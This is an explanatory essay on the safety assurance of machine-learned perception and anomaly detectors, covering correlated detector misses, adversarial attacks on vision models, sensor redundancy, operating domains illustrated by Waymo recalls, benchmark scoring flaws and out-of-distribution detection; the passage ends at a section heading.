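Object detectors make both momentary and persistent errors. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies cases in which an object's score drops in one frame but is high in the frames before and after. A tracker can usually cover those misses. Motro and Ghosh argue that many others persist, because a detector tends to give the same answer when it sees the same object in nearly the same surroundings. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) treats an error as persistent if it appears in at least 10 of 15 frames (about half a second of video).

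Comparing neighbouring frames can reveal some of a detector's misses. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) uses the movement of pixels between frames to estimate where a pedestrian's box should be, and flags cases where the detector reports nothing there. In controlled tests, it found missed pedestrians with few false alarms. But the method relies on detections in nearby frames, so it does little for someone the detector never finds.

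### Why a detector keeps missing the same object

One cause of errors is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background to identify bears. A pedestrian detector could similarly rely on the stripes of a crossing and detect people less reliably when they cross elsewhere. Testers can look for such a cue by placing the same person against different backgrounds and checking whether the score changes. Collecting more images of the same kind won't stop the system from relying on the cue, because the cue predicts the right answer in those images too.

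Rare classes also cause errors. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, gives the example of a system that ignores a skateboard because the skateboard moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. A single image doesn't show speed, so this error would have to arise in a stage that uses motion, and a perfect score on still images would not rule it out.

Darkness, fog, rain and glare remove information from the image, and an average error rate can hide how many more errors they cause. Suppose a detector misses 30 percent of pedestrians at night and 1.6 percent by day. If night scenes make up 5 percent of the test set, its overall miss rate is 3 percent. The 3 percent figure no longer applies if the car later drives mostly at night, which is a case of distribution shift. An overall rate can also hide higher miss rates for some groups of people.

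In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) proposes reporting results separately for risky conditions, including night, glare, motion blur, crowds, distant pedestrians and people partly hidden by vehicles. The prototype sorts images using simple measurements, such as average brightness for night and the height of a person's bounding box for distance. These are easy to apply to an existing test set, but they are rough, so the prototype may classify a dim tunnel at noon as night.

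Label errors can also distort the test results. Suppose annotators overlook one pedestrian in 200, mostly people in deep shadow, and the detector misses the same people. The test counts those misses as correct because the labels show nobody there. If the detector instead finds one of them, the test records a false detection. Before anyone relies on a very low measured miss rate, a second team should check the labels, preferably using data from another sensor.

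### Deliberate attacks

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input, meant to make the model fail. In a digital attack, a program alters an image's pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers have also caused errors in vision systems by putting stickers on physical objects or modifying them in other ways.

RobustBench, a public benchmark, measures how well models resist digital attacks. In its best-known test, a model classifies small pictures of animals and vehicles after an attack program has changed each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly. At the end of 2024, the best models scored not much above 70 percent, according to the National Academies. Mathematical proofs of robustness cover only narrow classes of changes to an image.

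The three-in-ten rate is not an estimate of how often an attacker could fool a car, because the pictures are tiny, none of them shows a street, and the attacker controls every pixel. An attacker with a sticker has to make it work from changing distances and angles, and perhaps against several sensors. But a sticker that works stays in place. It can affect every frame as a car approaches, and every car that runs the same model, so the calculation for independent misses doesn't apply.

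An attacker also chooses the time and place, so the failure rate in ordinary driving is a poor guide to the risk. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) proposes combining the car industry's standard hazard analysis with its standard analysis of security threats. A sign hidden by mud and a sign altered by a vandal can lead to the same crash, and a combined analysis lets one team design a defence against both.

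### What lidar and radar add

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews how cameras, lidar and radar fail. Cameras give the most detail about what an object is, but glare, darkness and bad weather degrade their images. Lidar measures distance accurately and emits its own light, but fog and rain scatter its pulses and dark surfaces absorb them. Radar measures distance and speed, and it works in the dark and performs well in bad weather. Its typical errors include ghost objects, which appear when radio waves bounce off several surfaces.

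Because the weaknesses differ, one sensor can often cover for another. How much this helps depends on how often they fail together. If two detectors each miss an object with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss it is

$$P(\text{both}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two detectors each miss 3 percent of the time and their misses are independent, both miss 0.09 percent of the time. That rises to 0.8 percent at a correlation of 0.25. At 0.6 it is 1.8 percent, so the second detector removes less than half of the misses. When misses are very rare, the rate at which both miss is close to the miss rate of one detector multiplied by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.25, adding the second detector can then reduce misses only by roughly a factor of four, however good each detector is.

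In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured such correlations on small images. They trained pairs of networks to recognise letters or everyday objects and varied the training data, the network design and the starting parameters. With the same training data, the correlation between errors was above 0.7. Separate training data reduced it to about 0.6, while a different design made almost no difference. Mildly penalising the networks for making the same mistakes helped slightly, but a strong penalty made the individual networks much less accurate.

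The correlation fell to about 0.25 when each network received a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a stand-in for different sensors. This supports using lidar or radar rather than a second camera network. But the experiment included no real lidar or radar, and the tasks were simple, with error rates of roughly 10 to 30 percent. The correlation for rare misses on the road could be higher or lower, so developers have to measure it for their own sensors.

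Some conditions can affect several sensors at once. Heavy fog degrades both cameras and lidar. Heat and vibration can shift the sensors' alignment, so that the system places the same person in two different spots. A timing error has a similar effect. Possenti and colleagues have released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded data at four levels of severity. Developers can use it to find which combinations of faults defeat a particular system, but not how often those combinations occur.

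Combining sensors in one network, known as fusion, doesn't automatically provide a backup either. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) tested models that build road maps from camera and lidar data. The models got worse, to varying degrees, when they lost some or all of the camera images, even though the lidar data was intact. A network trained on both inputs may do badly with only one. Two separate detectors, either of which can trigger the brakes, avoid this problem, but the car then brakes for the false detections of both.

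### Deriving a detector's requirements from a hazard

Engineers can start from a crash and work out which errors would cause it, instead of starting from a benchmark. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) does this for a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, using a lidar detector at ten frames a second. Physics and simulation showed that, in the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, is enough to cause a collision. The tracker keeps a lost object until the ninth consecutive miss, so a crash takes at least 14 missed frames.

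On KITTI frames with a car ahead, the detector missed the car in 5.2 percent of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5 percent of 67 crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, the paper uses upper limits of 6.7 and 11 percent. It assumes that misses are independent over an approach of at most 55 frames, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of a crash per approach. Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of that bound, even though their measured miss rate was lower, because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher one. The paper also assumes that intersections are 500 metres apart with a stopped car at each, so the bound would allow about one crash every 5,000 kilometres.

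Most of these assumptions are cautious, so the true rate could be far lower. But assuming that misses are independent could make the bound too low. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. If it kept missing one stopped car in 1,000, the risk per approach would be ten times their bound.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies similar reasoning to a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a "No Entry" sign. The pilot remains the main safeguard, so the safety assessment rates a missing alert as a minor failure. It allows the learned component to miss a sign in at most 1 in 5,000 taxi operations. The component has 12 images in which to find the sign and confirms it after six detections in any order, so it fails if it misses the sign in seven or more:

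$$P(\text{fail}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

The target holds as long as p, the miss rate per image, stays below about 12.4 percent, and Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent. Testers would need about 26,400 independent images to check the error rate closely enough.

A detector that misses the sign in a tenth of all images can therefore meet a target of 1 in 5,000, provided the misses are independent. Pai accepts that successive images from a camera are not independent. He defends the assumption as a way to set requirements, but says that testers must not rely on it when they check whether the component meets them. This condition is essential because a detector that missed one sign in ten in every image, and always found the others, would satisfy the 10 percent limit yet fail in one taxi operation in ten, 500 times the allowed rate. Only tests on complete approaches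 to many different signs would reveal this problem.

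## Operating conditions and what happens when they change

A detector may have a far higher miss rate in snow than testers measured on dry streets in daylight, so nobody can say whether a learned component is good enough without stating the conditions. The operating domain specifies those conditions. Testers can then ask whether this version is safe enough on these roads, at these speeds and in this weather, rather than whether the model is safe in general.

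California law requires a manufacturer that wants to run driverless cars to identify the operating domain in its application to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), according to the state's utilities regulator (CPUC, 2026). The DMV issues a permit only if it is satisfied that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk.

### Outside the domain, new to the model, or rarely seen

The National Academies give the example of a Level 4 system designed only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. If fog forms, the car is outside the conditions it was designed for and should switch to its fallback.

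On a clear day, the same car might meet a kind of vehicle that didn't exist when engineers trained the model. The car is still inside its operating domain because every stated condition holds, but an open world will always contain some objects that are new to the model.

The car might also come to a part of the domain that the data covers thinly, such as a lane that a road crew has closed with cones. The developers knew about lane closures and had some examples, but not enough of them, or none at this speed or on this kind of bend.

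| Situation | What the developers knew | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the domain | They excluded these conditions | Recognise the boundary and use the fallback |
| Novelty inside the domain | They did not foresee the object or event | Notice that something is unfamiliar, slow down, retrain later |
| Thin coverage | They foresaw it but had too few examples | Collect and test more, or exclude the condition |

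A crash report often doesn't show which of these happened, because in each case the car does the wrong thing. If the operating domain lists "freeways" without excluding roadworks, it includes them, and the developer has claimed that the car can handle them.

### Why the data stop matching the road

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies trace it to gaps in the data, simulation, and changes in how often events occur.

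A model trained only on clear photographs of stop signs, for example, would have difficulty with photographs taken in harsh conditions. In another example, a robot arm's success at gripping objects drops drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes. An operating domain therefore has to cover the machine's own hardware as well as its surroundings.

Developers use simulation because they can't collect enough real examples of rare and dangerous events. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, trained its software on thousands of synthetic scenarios before opening freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025). By then it had also staged rare events on private tracks and given employees freeway rides for more than a year. But a model can learn the wrong thing from small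 details of a simulation. If simulated cones always stand upright in an even row, the model may come to rely on that pattern, which a real closure won't match when lorries have knocked half the cones flat.

A change in frequency can raise the error rate of an unchanged model, as more night driving did for the pedestrian detector. If $w_k$ is the share of trips that involve situation k and $e_k$ is the chance of an error in it, the overall error rate is approximately

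$$R = \sum_k w_k\, e_k$$

Suppose a car mishandles one lane closure in 500 and makes no other mistakes. If one trip in 1,000 includes a closure, the car makes a mistake once in 500,000 trips. If the company then adds night-time freeway routes, where one trip in 20 includes a closure, the car makes a mistake once in 10,000 trips on those routes. The National Academies describe the same effect in hospitals, where a model trained on scans from a university hospital makes more errors at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients.

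### Stopped school buses

Waymo has left an unusually detailed record of such failures, partly because it has to file a recall with NHTSA when it corrects a safety defect. These recalls are usually software updates that don't require returning the cars to a workshop.

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus and then drove on. In October, NHTSA opened an investigation into an incident in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought there had probably been other incidents.

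Waymo gives the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions.

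School buses were a familiar and foreseeable part of the operating domain. The cars had usually recognised the bus, since they stopped for it. But a planning feature that had worked before began to receive different predictions because the software had changed, even though the street had not. This is a distribution shift inside the car. It comes closest to thin coverage, because the tests before release evidently didn't include enough stops for school buses to expose the problem. If the new version failed at one stop in 3,000, a test with 300 stops would show no failure about nine times out of ten.

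Incidents continued after the correction. Austin's school district counted its 20th citation on 1 December (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Waymo linked only 12 to the August release, so at least eight had another cause or one that Waymo hadn't traced. By late January, the district had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta's schools had documented nine (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026).

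One of the January incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A software update that keeps the car from moving off on its own does not correct a remote worker's wrong answer.

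Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had called the September incident an "edge case". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when the company announced the recall, it said its fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service around schools. Its chief safety officer later pointed to the thousands of school bus encounters that its cars handle safely every week. That claim is compatible with 23 violations, but a low failure rate does not show that the fix worked.

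In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If this is true, it is good evidence of improvement, because Austin alone had recorded more than one citation a week in the autumn of 2025, and at that rate about 20 school weeks without any would be very unlikely by chance. However, citations depend on cameras and police to catch violations. Most likely, the November 2025 update removed one cause and later changes, which Waymo has not described in its recall filing, dealt with others.

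### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo narrowed the domain the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads where and when the risk of flooding was high. In May it filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles while it was still developing a permanent remedy.

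Coverage was thin again, this time of how the system should respond to the hazard rather than how it should perceive it. The system detected the hazard and slowed the car, but slowing only helps if the car then stops when it is still unclear whether it is safe to continue. Floods are also foreseeable. Months earlier, a Waymo engineer had listed hydroplaning among freeway hazards and said a car might take surface streets instead in heavy rain.

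In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). This suggests that the April restrictions had not covered every storm or every road that could flood.

### Freeway construction zones

When Waymo launched its freeway service in November 2025, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways and that the company had made sure its system could handle such cases. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* also quotes Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who warned that miles driven at low speed don't necessarily predict what happens at high speed.

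In the first known cases, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo stopped its freeway service the next day. It concluded that the system had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

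Waymo filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles in June. In a July update to the filing, it told NHTSA that the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. The company said it had also changed its procedures for planned closures and made more remote help available. According to the update, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, but press reports, including *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026), date the return of freeway rides to late July.

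On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo halted freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued tests with specialists behind the wheel.

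Waymo said that the Route 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) quotes the company calling them "largely isolated incidents" and citing a crash record much better than that of human drivers. That record covers all of Waymo's driving, so it provides little information about what happens at a lane closure.

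On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still developing a remedy when The Straits Times published *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The second followed a collision at an intersection, where a car had obeyed an officer's signal but then had its view of the officer blocked. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

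Construction zones were inside the domain and Waymo had named them in advance, so these cases began as a problem of thin coverage. But once a car is behind the cones, it is somewhere no one designed it to drive, and it has left its domain without detecting the change.

It is also doubtful that the events were "isolated", because they came in groups of five, seven and three. The cars share their software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next to arrive probably will too. Long quiet periods between groups are therefore to be expected, and the uneventful summer was weak evidence that the June fix had worked. Engineers can replay the events of 18 May and confirm that the new software keeps cars out of the closed lanes, but they used those events to design the fix. A fair test needs closures that weren't used in the design, with different signs, layouts and lighting.

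### Narrowing the domain

When a model fails in some condition, the best immediate remedy is often to stop operating in that condition. Waymo did this within hours after the April flood, whereas retraining and testing take weeks or months. The restriction can rely on information from outside the car, and the rest of the service can continue, as Waymo's did on surface streets in November. However, it moves some risk elsewhere, because a trip that avoids the freeway passes more junctions and pedestrians, though at lower speeds.

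How well an exclusion works depends on how the car can tell that it applies.

| Excluded condition | Source of information | How the exclusion can fail |
|---|---|---|
| All freeways | Map and satellite position | Rarely, for instance through a wrong map |
| Planned closures | Road agencies' schedules | A crew starts early or closes another lane |
| Flood-prone roads in heavy rain | Weather data and map | A local downpour or a blocked drain |
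| Any closed lane | The car's own sensors | The model doesn't recognise the cones |

An operator can use a map to keep its cars off all freeways, but it then loses its whole freeway service. Banning only closed lanes would preserve nearly all of that service, but the cars would have to recognise a closed lane, which they failed to do. The National Academies point out more generally that a detector for the limits of a system's operating conditions will itself make errors if it relies on a learned component. Those errors tend to occur at dangerous moments, because the weakness that keeps a model from handling a construction zone can also keep it from detecting one.

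The required reliability is high. If a fleet passes 1,000 lane closures a week and misses one in 500, it will enter two closed lanes every week. To enter no more than one a year, it can miss only about one in 52,000.

Recognizing a change in conditions late is more dangerous at high speed. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins points out that delays in contacting remote staff become a serious problem at freeway speeds. At 65 mph, a car covers about 145 metres in the five seconds a person might take to look at the images and answer. Developers can add a margin, for example by keeping cars off a freeway for several miles around scheduled work, or by requiring them to slow at the first sign of a cone. Both measures reduce service, and the second still depends on the car detecting the cone.

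Narrowing the operating domain helps least against novelty, because something unforeseen can happen in any domain less controlled than a closed track. A system in such a domain needs a way to detect, while it is running, that its input is unlike anything in its training data. Retraining on the new cases helps later, but it produces a new version, and the August 2025 release showed that a new version can fail at something the old one did well. A judgement that a model is fit for its domain therefore applies only to the version that was assessed.

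## Anomaly detection in machines and in models

Engineers use the term "anomaly detection" for two jobs. One is monitoring a machine, such as a turbine, a pump or an aircraft engine, for signs of a fault. The other is monitoring a learned component for inputs unlike its training data, so that a driverless car, for example, can detect situations its developers did not foresee. The mathematics is much the same in both, but a missed anomaly is usually worse in the car, which may have no separate automatic shutdown system as a backup.

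### Finding faults in a machine

A plant that has run well for years has few recordings of faults, so engineers usually train a fault detector only on data from normal operation. The detector gives each reading, or each short window of readings, an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Many detectors use prediction error as the score. As Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, explain, some models forecast the next readings from recent ones, while others compress a window of readings and then try to rebuild it. A model that has learned only normal patterns should do either task badly when the machine behaves abnormally. If w is the measured window of τ readings and ŵ the model's version of it, the score is

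$$A(w) = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\lVert w - \hat{w}\rVert^2$$

A model might predict the temperature of a turbine bearing from the load, the speed and the outside air temperature. A reading of 70°C may be normal at full load in summer. If the bearing reads 70°C on a cold night at half load, when the model predicts 58°C, the 12-degree gap is a reason to inspect it. Forecasts based on the bearing's own recent temperatures are worse at detecting slow wear, because those readings drift with the fault and the forecast error stays small.

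Density methods estimate how often normal operation produced readings like the current one, and flag the rare ones. They can catch odd combinations of readings, such as a pump's high pressure with low flow. Each may be within its usual range, but the two hardly ever occur together unless something is blocking the pipe. Distance methods measure how far the current reading lies from its nearest neighbours in the normal data. Engineers have to rescale the sensor readings first, or the sensor that produces the largest numbers will dominate the distance.

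When engineers have no recorded faults to calibrate against, they often set the detector's alarm threshold at a percentile of the anomaly scores from normal operation. At the 99th percentile, the detector will raise a false alarm on about 1 percent of normal readings. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector misses more faults or finds them later.

### Adding a detector or replacing the trip

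The bearing in the earlier example seizes once in ten years, and its vibration trip fails to stop the machine after a seizure about once in 10,000 years. Suppose a learned detector warns of 80 percent of these seizures early enough for someone to stop the machine. If the plant keeps the trip, the trip has to act in only a fifth of the cases, and the machine keeps running after a seizure about once in 50,000 years. If the plant removes the trip and relies on the detector, the machine keeps running after a seizure about once in 50 years.

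Overestimating the detector's quality is also much more dangerous in the plant without the trip. If the detector turns out to be useless, the plant with the trip has an unprotected seizure once in 10,000 years, which was acceptable before, while the plant without the trip has one every ten years. An advisory detector therefore needs much less evidence than one that replaces existing protection, as long as it can't interfere with the trip and staff don't cut back on inspections because of it.

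### Rare faults and frequent alarms

Suppose one reading in 100,000 comes from a faulty machine, and a detector flags 99 percent of the faulty readings and 1 percent of the normal ones. Out of ten million readings, 100 are faulty and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags about 100,000 of the normal readings. With b for the share of readings that are faulty (the base rate), r for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

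$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)} \approx 0.001$$

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, even though the detector seems almost perfect. Improving the detection rate to 100 percent would barely change that proportion. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

With one reading a minute, this detector raises about 14 false alarms a day, while a faulty reading comes about once in 69 days. People who receive mostly false alarms tend to respond more slowly, silence the alarm or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue. If the staff can't tell real alarms from false ones and investigate only one in ten, they will find only about 10 percent of faulty readings, even if the detector flags 99 percent. The detector's test results, though still correct, would then overstate the protection the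 plant gets.

Engineers can require several alarms in a row before alerting anyone. Requiring three would delay each alert by two minutes and, if false alarms were independent, reduce them from 14 a day to about one every two years. But false alarms are not independent, for much the same reason that a vision model's misses are not. A loose sensor can produce strange readings for hours, each of which will look like a fault.

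Knowledge of the machine can also reduce false alarms. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (Scaramuzza and Tamburri, 2026) describes a remotely operated vehicle that buries power cables at offshore wind farms. A guide pushes the cable down into the trench and retracts if the force passes a safety limit. Retracting protects the cable but may leave it too shallow, which means a costly second pass. A model warns operators of force peaks up to three minutes ahead, and the existing limit stays in place.

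Four experts listed what they thought caused the peaks, such as steering, higher speed and dense soil, and the researchers turned these into inputs they could test against the data. They calculated the delay from the distance between the digging tools and the guide. The tools sit about 15 metres ahead, so at 250 metres an hour, whatever they hit affects the guide about 3.6 minutes later. Adding this kind of knowledge halved the false alarms.

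The model reached an AUC of 0.84, meaning it scores a random moment before a peak higher than a random ordinary moment 84 percent of the time. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it doesn't show what share of the alarms would be real. Scaramuzza and Tamburri estimate that the warnings would cut unproductive time by 11 percent, but they got this figure by replaying recorded operations, which can't show whether tired operators would have followed the advice.

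### Benchmarks that overstate progress

Published results for fault detectors are often much better than a plant should expect. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the most popular test data, including collections from Yahoo and NASA. They could solve 316 of Yahoo's 367 series with a single line of code, such as one that flags any unusually large jump between consecutive readings. In about half of the NASA cases, the signal changed by several orders of magnitude, which can be detected without machine learning.

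They also found wrong labels and far too many anomalies. In some series, more than half of the test data was one long anomaly. Faults often came near the end, since recordings tend to stop when the machine breaks. The survey *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) points out that a detector can exploit this by guessing that the last readings are anomalous.

A usual way of scoring made matters worse. Under a rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags any single reading within a fault gets credit for the whole fault. The reasoning was that one alert is enough for someone to act, which is fair for a slow fault. But suppose a fault lasts 1,000 readings and a program flags 1 percent of all readings at random. The chance that it misses the entire fault is

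$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

It will almost certainly get full credit. If faults make up 5 percent of the data, 84 percent of its flagged readings count as correct after this adjustment. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, is about 0.91 with the adjustment and below 0.02 without it.

Kim and colleagues confirmed this on five widely used data sets from water plants, computer servers and spacecraft. Random anomaly scores reached an F1 between 0.80 and 0.97 with point adjustment and between 0.08 and 0.23 without it. With the adjustment, random scores beat every published method in the comparison on four of the five data sets. Most of the published methods were no better than an untrained network when evaluated without the adjustment.

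Newer work has largely responded to these criticisms. *PaAno* (2026), for example, drops point adjustment and uses a benchmark with corrected labels. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026), a preprint, tested the measures that have replaced point adjustment on a collection of 250 series. A single random attempt rarely came close to the best real detector under any of them, but the best of 41 random attempts looked competitive on 98 percent of the series under one popular measure. Measures built on precision were largely unaffected, so a buyer should ask for results on those measures and for the number of runs behind the reported figure.

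Even a properly calculated benchmark score doesn't carry over to a plant where faults are much rarer. In the five data sets that Kim and colleagues used, between 4 and 13 percent of the test readings were anomalous. If 10 percent of readings were anomalous, the detector from the base-rate example would look excellent, because 92 percent of its alarms would be real.

### Checking a model for unfamiliar inputs

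Out-of-distribution detection checks during operation whether an input is unlike the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe a cause of failure besides leaving the operating domain and having too little training data for some conditions. A traffic sign detector may fail to learn a sign that the training data covers well, because of how the developers set up the training. Comparing inputs with the training data won't reveal this failure, because the sign is in that data.

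The simplest test uses the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class k it knows and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The system treats an input as unfamiliar if the model's highest class probability is low. But the probabilities must add up to 1 across the known classes, and they depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of 8, 2 and 1 for car, cyclist and pedestrian give a probability of 99.7 percent for a car. Scores of −2, −8 and −9 give the same probability, although the input matches all three classes far less well. Some newer tests account for this by using the overall size of the raw scores.

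Feature distance applies the distance method from fault detection to a network's features, the list of numbers it computes internally from each input. The test measures how far these are from the features of stored training examples. Developers can also train an ensemble of several networks from different starting parameters and treat disagreement between them as a sign of an unfamiliar input. This takes several times as much computing, and networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, as the correlated errors in the experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues showed.

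### What a conformal test guarantees

Each of these methods produces a score that still needs a threshold. A conformal test sets the threshold with a known false alarm rate. Developers set aside n normal examples that they didn't use for training, and compute their scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. For a new input with score s, the test calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}$$

The numerator of p is one plus the number of set-aside examples that look at least as odd as the new input. The test raises an alarm if p is no greater than a chosen limit α. With 999 examples and α at 1 percent, it raises an alarm when the new input is among the ten oddest of the 1,000. If the new input is normal, it is equally likely to have any rank, so the test raises a false alarm at most 1 percent of the time. This guarantee holds for any score and any kind of model.

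The guarantee rests on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the normal examples and the new input is equally likely. This is true if they are all independent draws from the same distribution, but not if the developers collected their examples in summer and the car now drives in winter. The guarantee can therefore fail in the conditions that make people want a test.

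The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A program that scored inputs at random would satisfy it but catch just 1 percent of the unfamiliar inputs. With a 1 percent limit, testing every frame from a camera that records ten frames a second could raise 360 false alarms an hour, so developers need a much stricter limit or a test on whole stretches of driving.

Robotics researchers already use conformal thresholds to detect when a robot arm is about to fail. The arms run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses successful runs of three tasks to set a threshold that changes during a task, then tests it on seven other tasks. Runs of a new task aren't exchangeable with runs of the old ones, so the conformal guarantee doesn't formally apply to new tasks, and only testing can show how well the threshold works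 on them. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this weakness by training and calibrating detectors on altered versions of a task.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either one does. On six real-world tasks, each detector did well on some, but only the combination did well on nearly all. However, the combination can also raise more false alarms. If each detector raises them in 5 percent of successful runs, the pair may do so in up to 10 percent. That may be tolerable for current research robots, which fail often. The three models in *FailureSpot* failed in roughly 19 to 46 percent of runs, so even a mediocre detector's alarms would often be correct. A robot good enough to work near people would fail far less often, so most of the same detector's alarms would be false.

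### When a detector can learn what is new

Developers train an out-of-distribution detector without examples of most of the inputs it has to catch. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when this can work. They call detection learnable if some training method approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows, whatever the familiar and new inputs are within a stated range of possibilities.

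Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable in general when familiar and new inputs can overlap, meaning that the same image could belong to either group. Even without overlap, detection with a standard type of neural network is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that meeting it gives no practical assurance. The paper also finds favourable cases, such as new images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. It concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

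Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) clarify the reason in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and nothing in the data determines whether an input in a gap is familiar or new. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that ruling out overlap between familiar and new inputs is not enough even under a weaker definition of learnability, which lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. But if every new input is at least some known distance from every familiar one, anything closer than that to a training example must be familiar. A detector can accept those inputs and reject everything else, and it will wrongly reject fewer familiar inputs as examples accumulate.

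This may explain why detectors do well on benchmarks, where the new images often come from obviously different categories. I doubt that the differences are as clear on streets. A person in a costume differs only in degree from an ordinary pedestrian, as a closed lane does from an open one. The theorems show that a detector's success on a particular street depends on facts about that street that the training data can't establish, not that the detector will fail there.

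### Features that a model never learned

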